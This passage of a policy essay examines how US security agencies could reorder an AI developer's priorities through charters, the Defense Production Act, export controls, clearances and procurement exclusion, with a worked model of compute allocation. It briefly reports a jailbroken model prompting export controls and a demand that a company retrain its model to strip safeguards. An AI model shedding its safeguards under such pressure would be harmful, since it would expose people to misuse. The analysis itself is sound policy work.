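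Michael Kuiken, another commissioner, made an argument that does not depend on Beijing's intentions. When Axios asked him what the project would entail, he said that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover (*US China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025). If AGI is that valuable, a government might want a large program even without a rival. But it would have less reason to hurry, since a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to do more testing. Publicly declaring a race could also persuade China to join it.

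### USCC's later reports

Congress is not known to have acted on the recommendation. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2025) highlights ten of its 28 recommendations, and none of the nine it describes publicly calls for an AGI program. The tenth is in a classified annex and concerns "advanced technology competition" with China, so it could include such a program.

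The closest public equivalent is "Quantum First", a national goal for the United States to achieve an advantage in quantum computing by 2030. USCC asked for money, laboratories and training programs to reach it. The target uses were cryptography and two civilian fields, drug discovery and materials science, whereas the AGI recommendation named no uses. For AI chips, USCC wanted a "rent" model, in which customers in countries such as China could use the more powerful exportable chips only through cloud providers, which would have to verify customers' identities and report suspicious activity.

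USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff research paper, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but describes the competition differently, concentrating on China's factories. Free Chinese models need less compute to run, and their use across manufacturing generates data that can improve the next systems. China could therefore gain an advantage even if American controls on training compute worked. If the paper is right, getting to AGI first would not be enough to win the competition, and a project that took chips and engineers away from ordinary industry might be a mistake.

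USCC's next annual report, *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), came out on November 18 with a chapter on China's attempt to control AI technology "from Wafer to Weights". Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarized the report's 30 recommendations and mentioned no AGI program. USCC now wants independent security checks on Chinese open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) before Americans use them in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. It would also require exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that their sales to China do not take manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. This would give American buyers priority over Chinese ones, but would not give the Pentagon priority over civilian buyers. A change of leadership does not explain the shift in recommendations, because Kuiken had become vice chair.

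### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, on his own website. According to Fortune (2025), it made him suddenly famous outside the small world of AI safety. He later started a hedge fund of the same name, so he now has a financial stake in some of his forecasts, though he made them before starting the fund.

The chapter on the government, *IV. The Project*, is mainly a prediction. Aschenbrenner expected officials to become alarmed in 2026 or 2027, as AI systems grew more capable and one of them did something frightening, perhaps helping a novice make a biological weapon. Some form of government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move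 to a secure site.

He did not think this required "literal nationalization". The government might deal with AI companies as the Pentagon deals with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, or it might form a joint venture with the developers and the cloud providers. Either way, the result would be "functionally a project of the national security state". He noted that this would give private companies a larger role than is usual for weapons of mass destruction, since companies make parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one.

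Aschenbrenner gives four main reasons for putting the state in charge:

- Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, would be the most powerful weapon in the world, and a company's chief executive should not command it.
- No startup can protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service.
- Competing companies would find it hard to slow down for safety, even if each of them wanted to.
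- Only a government can negotiate with rivals and enforce rules against the spread of dangerous systems.

The first reason is about democracy as much as defense. Aschenbrenner argues that laws, courts and the habits of military officers have long kept the American armed forces under control, whereas an AI company's special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them. (He seems to mean OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.) He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials and that Congress should know about the project. Most of Congress did not know about the original Manhattan Project. These are sensible checks against a secret seizure of power, but they would do less to keep military work from taking priority. The Senate also confirmed the members of the Atomic Energy Commission, who still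 put weapons first.

The third reason now has some evidence against it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to slow development that month, and that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. Competitors can evidently slow down without a merger, at least for a while. But a company can withdraw its pledge at any time, and neither company could require other developers to slow down.

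In Aschenbrenner's scenario, military work must take priority, at least at first. He expects superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so the armed forces would need wholesale replacement. The project would initially concentrate on defense against threats such as superhuman hacking and drone swarms that could destroy American nuclear forces. Companies would turn to civilian uses "once the initial peril has passed". He doesn't explain who would decide that it had passed, or how.

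His examples of this sequence are encouraging, but they omit how long civilian use can take to follow. Nuclear power followed the bomb, and Boeing used what it learned from making bombers to build the 707 airliner. But the Atomic Energy Commission was almost 18 years old before it permitted a competitive power station, and by then the Navy's reactor design had a long lead. A similar delay for AI would be odd, because civilian customers already use it and would have to give it up.

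Safety would also depend on the people in charge of defense. In one of Aschenbrenner's hypothetical cases, test results are ambiguous and the project's leaders are considering delaying a training run by three months when they learn that China has stolen their model and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner says he is not confident a government would handle this well, but he thinks it would do better than companies left to themselves. That may be true of the chain of command, but leaders whose main job is to beat China would probably give more weight to the theft than to the ambiguous tests.

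### Is a government project inevitable?

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, disputes his prediction. Armies depend completely on electricity, steel, explosives and computers, yet no Manhattan Project produced them, and private companies do most of the production. For many such technologies, the government is "a mere customer" and often not the largest. The essay argues that nationalizing an industry is expensive and that a country can keep its secrets and its technological lead without doing so.

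The examples fit AI better than plutonium does in that AI is useful to nearly everyone. They fit less well if AGI arrives quickly and gives its first owner a large advantage, because nobody worried that the first company with a good dynamo could overthrow the government. A commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* split Aschenbrenner's prediction into two parts. The commenter considered it inevitable that military and intelligence agencies would get involved, but only plausible that their involvement would look more like nationalization than ordinary defense contracting.

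By December 2026 the first part had clearly come true, as the Pentagon's agreements for its classified networks show. The second part had not, because the developers remained separate companies with their own shareholders and many civilian customers. Aschenbrenner's timeline allows another two years for that, but the administration has so far used contracts, export controls and informal pressure, which are much cheaper than a merger. A government can therefore redirect a company's work without owning it, by getting first claim on that work, and a private company has no chartered purposes for outsiders to enforce.

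### Gladstone AI and the problem of security

Gladstone AI, a company that advises the government on AI risks, published *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) after 12 months of research. The report treats USCC's recommendation and Aschenbrenner's essay as signs of growing support for a national project, and focuses mostly on how to protect one. It argues that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated the frontier laboratories, and that spies and saboteurs could undo any lead a project gained.

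In this argument, the goal is to reach superintelligence without losing it to China, and who owns the developer is secondary. A private company with government guards, vetted staff and a hardened data center might satisfy Gladstone's main concern as well as a state laboratory would. Gladstone's case for security also doesn't require that the military use the results first.

In practice, protecting a developer's models from foreign spies would be hard to separate from turning them to military and intelligence use. The agencies that know how to stop foreign spies also want the models. Once researchers need clearances to enter the building, those agencies can influence whom the developer hires and what it publishes. Foreign scientists, who make up a large part of the field, might have to leave. A developer that accepted all of this to protect its models could find a few years later that hardly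 anyone outside the national security agencies could use or check its work.

Gladstone's remedy is also in some tension with its warning. If Chinese intelligence is already inside every laboratory, merging the laboratories would put its agents in the same place as everyone's secrets. The government would have to find the spies first, and a race would not leave time for that. Supporters can reply that the present arrangement is worse because the companies have weaker defenses and less help finding intruders. That seems right, but it is a stronger argument for improving the companies' security now than for merging them later.

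### The Genesis Mission

The plan the government adopted is much less ambitious. Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, with an executive order that compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directed the energy secretary to build an "American Science and Security Platform" combining the national laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI models and automated experiments. It did not make AGI a goal or create a new developer.

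The order gave the Energy Department 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific problems to work on, in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy, critical materials, quantum science and semiconductors, and 270 days to show that the platform could make progress on at least one. The department's broader aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

The order provided no money and made the work subject to congressional appropriations. In December 2025 the department announced just over $320 million in related investments, less than 4% of the fiscal 2026 budget of its Office of Science and under 2% of its nuclear weapons budget. The department's planned supercomputers are worth much more, but they would have served scientists and weapons designers even without the order. Also in December, the department signed collaboration agreements with 24 organizations, including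 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all of which kept ownership of their own models.

National laboratories are therefore the first customers, and the government owns the platform. The mission permits military work without giving it priority, since "security" is in the platform's name and the department's weapons laboratories can use it. How much of the work is military will depend on ordinary decisions about which problems to fund and who gets time on the machines. The public can follow those decisions more easily from a published list of problems than from a general instruction to win a race, although weapons research on the platform would be largely hidden from them.

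A state AGI project is also absent from the priorities of the administration's wider AI policy. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, summarized its AI Action Plan for a House committee under three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. A state project would fit badly with removing barriers to innovation. It would also fit badly with exporting American technology, because foreign governments would have good reason to avoid AI from a developer that the American military controlled.

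### The danger of sabotage

The best-known objection to a state AGI project comes from people who also worry about China. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that a Manhattan Project for AGI assumes rivals will stand by while the United States builds a decisive weapon, and that China would be more likely to try to stop it.

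*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff between rival states that it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival making a bid for AI dominance starts by spying on the project. It can then secretly sabotage it, for instance by hacking a training run to make the model worse. If this fails, it can attack a data center's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Each side knows that the other can do these things, so neither tries for a monopoly. A giant secure compound would be easy to spot from space, and its purpose would be hard to disguise.

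Supporters of a government project reply that data centers are already targets, whoever owns them, and that private companies are less able to guard them. Situational Awareness cites protection against sabotage and attack as a reason for government involvement. Supporters also argue that a rival may not know when to strike, because progress can come from better algorithms, which satellite pictures don't show, and that bombing a building in the United States would risk a war that China might lose. To make rivals less desperate, Aschenbrenner would also offer to share the peaceful benefits and promise not to use superintelligence against countries that gave up their own projects.

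These replies weaken the idea that MAIM would keep the peace, but they do not make a race much safer. A rival that cannot tell how close a project is to success might hold back, or it might attack early for fear of waiting too long. An offer to share benefits would help only if China believed it, and China would have less reason to believe it if the US military were the project's first customer.

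The objection is more to the project's purpose than to who owns it. A private company working toward AGI under USCC's contracts and DX rating would look much the same to Beijing as a state laboratory. A publicly owned developer that worked on medicine and opened its research to foreign inspectors would look less threatening. Hendrycks and his coauthors accept a good deal of military AI work, and they want the United States to build drones and secure its supply of chips, but they oppose giving the military a monopoly on the most powerful systems.

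### Three cases for nationalization

Supporters of state control can argue from security, democratic accountability or the distribution of wealth. The security case resembles Aschenbrenner's argument that a weapon this powerful belongs under military command. Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces, put a harsher version to the technology industry in March 2026. He warned that if companies eliminated white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military, the government would nationalize their technology. He was in effect advising other companies to cooperate with the Pentagon to avoid a takeover, not recommending one.

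Karp's warning is unusual because it makes military priority a condition of staying private. A developer that took his advice could end up doing the same work as a nationalized one, without a statute, a public debate or compensation for its shareholders. The threat does not have to be very credible to work, because directors who thought there was a 5% chance of losing the whole company might reasonably agree to a contract they would otherwise turn down.

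Altman expressed a milder view that same month while answering questions on X, shortly after OpenAI had made its own agreement with the Pentagon. He wrote that he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this did not look likely on the current path. He also wanted close cooperation between governments and companies. His remarks were too brief to establish whether the military would be the first customer, and they were easy to make if he did not expect to give up his company.

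The democratic case for nationalization is that a few executives should not make decisions that affect everyone. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Public ownership would make the developer answer to elected officials, who could require safety tests and publish the results. Sitaraman and Pascal's proposal for public AI draws on some of the same ideas.

An ordinary government agency answers to the commander in chief, so a law that only moved OpenAI into the executive branch would bring its researchers closer to the Pentagon. If public ownership is meant to keep AGI out of military hands, the law would also have to specify who appoints OpenAI's leaders, what they may refuse and who can overrule them.

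On the left, the argument is often about jobs and money. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders and his committee's Democratic staff published a report on AI and employment. It recommended that large companies give workers stock and board seats, and that companies pay a tax when they replace workers with machines. These measures would share the gains from automation without putting a government department in charge, and they do not address military work. An employee-owned developer could still take a Pentagon contract, although its workers could vote against it, which employees at most companies cannot do.

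### What a takeover would cost

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes nationalization. He has argued for years that central control of advanced computing would slow innovation and create new dangers by concentrating so much power in the state. Aschenbrenner's point that nobody should have sole command of superintelligence would, on this view, apply to the president too. Thierer's argument concerns government control in general, but it is also a reason to oppose military priority, since civilians can buy from whichever supplier the military neglects. That option does not help civilians much if every supplier wants the same contracts.

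Nationalization would be very expensive because the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for private property it takes. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in an October 2025 share sale, which is nearly half the total in the Senate's 2027 bill for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. To end the competition between AI companies, the government would need to buy the others too.

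Even then, the government might not get what it paid for. OpenAI rents much of its compute from other companies, so the government would have to take over its leases or seize the data centers as well. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's spending commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A private company meets such commitments with money from customers and investors, many of whom would leave after a takeover. Researchers could leave too, because buying the company's patents and model weights would not oblige them to stay. Those who cared most about safety or civilian uses might be among the first to resign.

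A president would also need legal authority to seize a private AGI developer. In 1952 Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authorization from Congress. He had not faced this obstacle when he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, because Congress had already given him power over the Atomic Energy Commission's production. Redirecting a chartered AGI developer would be much easier than seizing a private one.

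The cost could lead a government to prioritize military work. After spending hundreds of billions of dollars, it would need to justify the expense, and national defense is the easiest justification to get through Congress. A takeover first presented as a public benefit could therefore end up dependent on the defense budget.

### Buying shares instead

Shareholdings are a cheaper option, and the one that has interested the Trump administration most. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation, the 5% stake it has discussed with the government was worth $25 billion, 125 times the ceiling of its 2025 Pentagon contract.

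The government's earlier purchase of a stake in Intel suggests what such a stake might mean for military priority. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. About $3.2 billion of the $8.9 billion it paid came from a program to make secure chips for the military. Intel had already accepted that work, so the purchase added no new duty, but it gave the government a financial interest in Intel's sales to other customers.

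The Pentagon went further in its deal with MP Materials, a mining company. In July 2025 it agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock, which put it on course to become the largest shareholder with about 15%. It also guaranteed a minimum price for some of the company's rare earth products for ten years, and promised that military and commercial customers would buy the magnets from a planned factory. The deal gave the company the security to build a plant that private investors might not have paid for, and civilian buyers can get some of the magnets. But with the Pentagon as its shareholder, guarantor and likely customer, the company would find it hard to refuse the Pentagon anything important while the deal lasted.

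An AI company with the same arrangement would be in a similar position, and which department held the shares could matter more than how many there were. The Treasury would mostly want the shares to gain value, so it would have a reason, though a weak one, to protect the company's commercial business. Suppose the Pentagon took over computing capacity that would have earned the company $1 billion in profit. A government with 5% of the shares would bear $50 million of the loss, and the other shareholders would bear the rest. If the Pentagon held the stake itself, it would probably consider $50 million a small price for the compute.

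A share purchase also doesn't commit the developer to any particular purpose. USCC's program would have needed an act of Congress, and a nationalization law would have to include some purpose for the new body. Shares come with votes and dividends, and the government can use the votes to promote safety, profit or military work as its priorities change. Much of the administration's AI policy is similarly flexible. Lau and colleagues report that leading AI executives signed an accord with Trump on the safety of frontier models on September 29, 2026, the same month that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two binding safety bills. An accord can be useful while both sides want to keep it, but Trump had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month. A developer that relied on his goodwill to protect its civilian work would have little protection if he changed his mind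 again.

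## By what means can a security customer reorder a developer's priorities?

A security customer can reorder a developer's priorities through its charter, its budget, its leaders and staff, or its place in the queue for compute. Several of these work only on a chartered or state-owned developer, because a private company has no statutory purposes for Congress to rank and no leaders for the president to appoint. But the government can still require a private company to fill military orders first, restrict its exports, or stop buying from it.

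| Means | Legal basis | Whom it reaches | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked purposes | The charter | Chartered developers | Only Congress can change a statutory ranking |
| Production targets | The charter, or a contract | Chartered and state-owned developers; private ones by contract | A company can decline the contract |
| Appropriations | Congress's constitutional power over spending | Mainly developers that live on public money | Agencies must follow the purposes Congress sets |
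| Priority ratings and allocation | Defense Production Act | All developers | Weak for products a developer does not already supply |
| Classification and clearances | Executive orders and several statutes | State-owned developers; private ones mostly through secret contracts | Private research is largely exempt |
| Appointments | The Constitution and the charter | Chartered and state-owned developers | Senate consent and any protection from dismissal |
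| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Any developer with foreign users or staff | Domestic use by Americans stays legal |
| Exclusion from government work | Procurement law | Developers that want government contracts | Little force against a developer with other income |

The military controls few of these means by itself, so a Pentagon official who wants to pressure a developer will often need help from another part of the government. Congress writes charters and budgets, and the Commerce Department runs export controls and the priority system.

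### Purposes, targets and appointments

When a charter ranks defense first, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did, a manager who delays a military job to finish safety research has to explain why the law allows it, while one who delays the safety research does not. The ranking does not determine how much work each purpose gets, so a customer that wants a particular amount needs something more precise.

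A production target is more precise. If the law lets the president set a developer's yearly output, he can commit most of the developer's capacity by choosing a high number. For AI, the target might be a number of systems delivered or a date by which a new model must run on classified networks. An agency can ask a private company for the same things in a contract, but the company can refuse to sign or charge more for faster delivery.

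Appointments can also shift a developer's priorities, though less visibly. Under the Constitution, the president nominates senior federal officers and the Senate confirms them. A leader who already shares the military's views does not need instructions, and one whom the president can dismiss at will may try to anticipate them. In a private company, the government can choose directors only if its shares or an agreement give it that right.

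### Public money

Nobody may spend money from the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it, so Congress can redirect a state-owned developer by funding one program and underfunding another. Military agencies can lobby for that through their allies on the appropriations committees. The Economy Act of 1932 also lets one federal agency pay another for work. If a chartered developer counted as an agency, the Pentagon could use its own funds to buy the developer's services without any change in the developer's budget.

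Appropriations restrain the military too. In September 2026 Trump signed a stopgap law that funds the government until December 11. The Pentagon generally cannot use that money to start new programs, sign multiyear contracts or raise production rates, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the law, *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*. An official who wanted to start a large new AI program in October would have had to find the money elsewhere or wait.

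### Priority ratings under the Defense Production Act

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers in Title I of the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. The government routinely uses the first to put its orders ahead of everyone else's. The second, the allocation power, goes much further and lets the president compel companies to accept contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the war, though both Trump and Biden used the broader authorities to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

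The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016) gives the detailed rules for the first power, though the Commerce Department has since updated parts of it. Orders can be rated DO or DX. A supplier must fill DO orders before unrated ones, and DX orders before both, whenever it could not otherwise meet the delivery dates. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute for July, and its customers want 50 units under a DX order, 40 under a DO order and 70 for unrated civilian work. The civilian customers would get 10 units. If the military could wait until August, the developer would not have to displace any civilian work.

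The Department of Defense (2022) put DO ratings on the vast majority of its contracts, but only the secretary of defense could approve a DX rating. The Navy's *Priorities and Allocations* rules reserve DX for programs such as missile defense, the submarines that carry Trident nuclear missiles, and the presidential helicopters. USCC's 2024 proposal would have given AGI a DX rating.

The effect of a rating depends on whether the developer is buying or selling. A DX rating on its purchases would move it ahead of other customers for chips and power equipment, which would help all of its work if it could use the new machines freely. If the Pentagon's orders from the developer carried a DX rating, military jobs would move ahead of the developer's other customers. Because every supplier must pass the rating on to its own suppliers, a rated order for an AI service could also give the developer a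 claim on rented computing capacity.

A developer's own safety research is in a weak position under these rules because it is usually not an order. A hospital with a contract at least has a place in the queue behind the rated orders, but an internal team that wants a week of compute to test a model has no contract, and its managers could not cite the test as a reason to miss a rated delivery date. The energy and homeland security secretaries can also approve programs for ratings, so a government safety test might get one if someone requested it.

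The rules do contain some protections for suppliers:

- A customer may not use a rating to get more than it needs, or to get it earlier than it needs it.
- A supplier may reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a customer that will not meet its regular terms of sale.
- It may also reject an order for something it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for it in two years. A developer could cite this rule to keep back a model that only its own researchers use.
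- Suppliers use ratings to obtain services, but not contracts of employment, so a rating can claim a developer's machines more easily than its researchers.

The Commerce Department can override the grounds for rejection. The system would also cover a state-owned developer, because the regulation's definition of a "person" can include the US government.

### Compelling a different product

The government's legal right to priority access to a model that a company already sells is well established. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to go further and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic tailor its model to the military's needs (Axios, *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026). Rozenshtein considers two demands the government might make in such a case.

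The government might demand the existing model without the company's limits on use. It could argue that this is the same product on different terms, and the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. The company could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it sells nobody a version without them. Neither argument is certain to win, though Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favors the government.

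The government might instead demand that the company retrain the model to remove its safeguards, but a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, argues that if Congress had meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily make, it would have said so clearly. Government agencies have taken the opposite view, but courts have been skeptical of officials who claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. A company might also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about how a model behaves.

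A chartered developer would find both demands harder to resist. A government body could hardly claim free-speech rights against the government, and officials might not need the Act at all if the charter already let the president give it orders.

Even a weak legal claim can be a useful threat. Because refusing a formal order can be a crime, a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court to intervene, which could take days. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the company gave in first. Outsiders might never learn that a threat had changed a developer's plans, since there would be no order to read.

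### Allocation and the Act's present status

The Commerce Department could use allocation to redirect a whole industry. It could make companies reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived. For example, it might require every large data center to keep 20% of its chips free for the Pentagon. It could also tell companies to take or avoid particular actions, or cap how much of a resource goes to a given use.

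Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the department may do this only if ratings would not meet defense needs, or would severely disrupt the civilian economy. It must first write a plan that estimates the effect on civilians. It must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers, without making any of them give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. That last protection would not work if Congress had merged the developers into one, because there would be no other supplier to share the burden.

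To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the government must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without appreciable hardship to civilians. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this finding as a condition for using any Title I power. But the regulation requires it only for market-wide control, which is more consistent with the Pentagon's practice of rating nearly every contract.

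Most of the Act is temporary. The stopgap law extended it from September 30 to December 11, 2026, so in early December it was still in force but would soon expire unless Congress acted again. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap passed 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House, but those votes were on funding the whole government and are weak evidence of support for the Act.

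A lapse of the Defense Production Act would not stop priority ratings altogether. The rating system also rests on the Selective Service Act of 1948 and related laws, so the Pentagon could probably continue to rate its own orders. Allocation would be more exposed, because the regulation cites only the Defense Production Act for it. A few of the Act's provisions are permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), including the section that protects companies from damages when they break other commitments to comply with an order. A developer that delayed a hospital's work to fill a rated order could cite that section if the hospital sued.

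A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the temporary powers to 2031 and let the president use the first title only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but as of mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version. The restriction may also be weaker than it sounds, since presidents have kept dozens of national emergencies in force at once.

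Title III of the Act also lets the government offer incentives through loans, subsidies and promises to buy. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 included about $30.4 billion for the Act, mostly for things such as minerals, chemicals and munitions. An offer to spend a small part of such a sum on a developer's data center might persuade the developer more than a threat would.

### Secrecy

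The president controls most classified information through executive orders. President Obama's 2009 order let officials classify only information that the government owned, produced or controlled. This mostly exempted a private company's own research, although the Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear weapons information from any source, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep a patent application secret. A state-owned developer's research would belong to the government from the start, so officials could classify much more of it.

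Only people with a security clearance can work on a secret project. In 1988, in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the Supreme Court ruled that an employment appeals board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying a worker a clearance. An agency therefore has wide freedom to keep a particular researcher off a project.

Clearance requirements can change a developer's priorities without any change in funding. If the head of safety has no clearance, she cannot review the classified version of a model, and someone the customer has approved will do it instead. Ambitious engineers may also seek clearances because the newest machines are in the secure building. A private company can avoid this by declining classified work, but that would be difficult once it had moved a third of its staff onto such work.

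### Export controls as leverage

U.S. export controls govern who abroad may receive a technology. They also apply within the country, where showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer can legally count as an export. The controls are a serious threat to AI companies because these companies employ many foreign researchers and serve customers worldwide online.

Controls in June 2026 barred "any foreign national," including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two of the company's models. Froman notes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that American citizens were still allowed to use them in theory. Anthropic responded to the controls by switching both models off worldwide for 18 days, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

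A senior administration official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Emil Michael gave a fuller account in October, saying that the government had found that someone had jailbroken a model (got around its safeguards), that Anthropic refused to pull it back, and that the company was under export controls within two hours. Both accounts give only the administration's side of the dispute.

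However, Michael was answering a broader question. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that interviewers from The Information asked him whether export controls were an appropriate way to do that, and he said they were. He mentioned earlier limits on exporting encryption and said the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* describes the threat as applying to companies that do not cooperate with the government, which could cover much more than a jailbroken model.

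Michael could not carry out the threat alone, because Commerce issues export controls. But he manages the Super Intelligence Force's relations with the AI companies, so a company that turned down a Pentagon request would be refusing someone who had publicly endorsed restricting its exports, even if he never linked the request to the restrictions.

Export controls are hard to fight in court, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 law from the usual judicial review of agency actions. But although they can stop a company from selling a model abroad, they cannot make it build a different one, and the government loses tax revenue and foreign influence while the model is unavailable. Michael's example of encryption is also partly discouraging for him, since the government relaxed most of those controls in 2000 after American companies had complained for years about lost sales.

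A chartered developer that served only American agencies would lose little from an export ban. It could still lose its foreign researchers, but the customer might not mind if those researchers had mostly worked on civilian projects.

### Exclusion from government work

An agency can usually stop buying from a company by letting a contract end. The Pentagon can go further under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which lets it formally exclude a supplier from its sensitive systems if it finds that the supplier poses a supply-chain risk, meaning roughly that an adversary might use the supplier's products for sabotage or spying. The law requires officials to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and to notify congressional committees. The law firm Jones Walker says the Pentagon used this section against Anthropic in 2026.

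A developer that loses its military contracts may lose even more business from other customers. A military contractor that uses the developer's model might have to remove it from its Pentagon work, and might find it simpler to remove it everywhere. A chartered developer that relied on military contracts would probably accept the customer's demands long before a formal finding, but one with secure public funding might even have more time for its civilian work if it lost those contracts.

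### Why countable work wins

A customer can also change a developer's priorities by rewarding what it can measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in a 1991 model of a worker with more than one task. In the simplest version, an hour of work is equally tiring whichever task the worker does. If she earns a fixed salary, she has no reason to neglect either task and will divide her time as her employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus for task A, whose results it can measure, but cannot do the same for task B, she spends all her time on A because only that work earns her extra money.

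The employer may therefore do better to pay no bonus, even if it can measure A perfectly. The result is weaker if doing A also makes B easier, or if the worker cares about B for its own sake. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the two tasks to different people, so that a strong reward for A doesn't draw anyone away from B.

The Pentagon can count the systems an AI developer delivers, their active users, the days between a model's public release and its arrival on a classified network, and the developer's refusals. Nobody can count the accidents that safety research has prevented, and a researcher who finds that a system is unsafe may seem only to have caused a delay. A customer could pay for each completed safety test, but this would encourage quick tests over difficult ones. Separate safety teams would help with the researchers' own incentives, but the executives who divide compute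 between the teams would still be able to count deliveries and not prevented accidents.

### A worked example

A simple model shows how a change in rewards can affect the division of compute. The numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted them to a real developer. Suppose the developer has *T* units of compute and gives *x* to security work and *T* − *x* to everything else. It chooses *x* to maximize

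*a*√*x* + *b*√(*T* − *x*)

The weights *a* and *b* stand for how much the developer's managers gain from each kind of work, in money, approval or progress toward their own goals. The square roots mean that each extra unit of compute is worth less than the one before. The best split follows in three steps:

1. One more small unit of compute adds *a*/(2√*x*) if it goes to security work and *b*/(2√(*T* − *x*)) if it goes to other work.
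2. At the best split these are equal, since otherwise the developer could gain by moving compute. So *a*√(*T* − *x*) = *b*√*x*.
3. Squaring both sides gives *a*²(*T* − *x*) = *b*²*x*, and therefore *x* = *T*·*a*²/(*a*² + *b*²).

| Case | Total compute | Security work | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (*a* = *b*) | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Security counts double (*a* = 2*b*) | 100 | 80 | 20 |
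| Same, and the customer pays for growth | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Same, with more growth | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| *a* = 2*b*, with 40 units reserved for other work | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Doubling the weight on security work changes the ratio of its compute to that of other work from 1:1 to 4:1. With 100 units of compute in total, other work drops from 50 units to 20. If the customer's money then raised the total to 150, the customer could truthfully say that it had raised other work from 20 units to 30, but other work would still have less than the 50 units it had before the weights changed. It regains those 50 units only when total compute reaches 250.

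The last row shows a ring-fence, a rule that reserves money, staff or compute for one purpose. It limits security work to 60 units but does not change what the managers want. At that split, one more unit of security work is worth about 1.6 times as much to them as one more unit of other work, so they would have a reason to keep looking for exceptions. A fixed reserve of 40 units for other work also has no effect once total compute passes 200 units, because other work would then get more than 40 anyway.

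The exact figures depend heavily on the model's use of square roots. With logarithms, doubling the weight would move the split to 67–33 rather than 80–20. The model also treats compute as easy to divide, although one training run can serve both kinds of work. It leaves out staff, secrecy, deadlines and the growing need for safety research as systems become more capable.

Spillovers are probably the most important omission. If each unit of security work benefited other purposes as much as a quarter of a unit spent on them directly, an 80–20 split would give those purposes the equivalent of 40 units, not 20. Work on protecting model weights might have a benefit like that, but tuning a model on secret surveillance data might have almost none. Other work can also benefit security. Research on reliability helps soldiers as well as civilians, so a customer that understood this would have its own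 reason to protect some of the other work.

### Small requests

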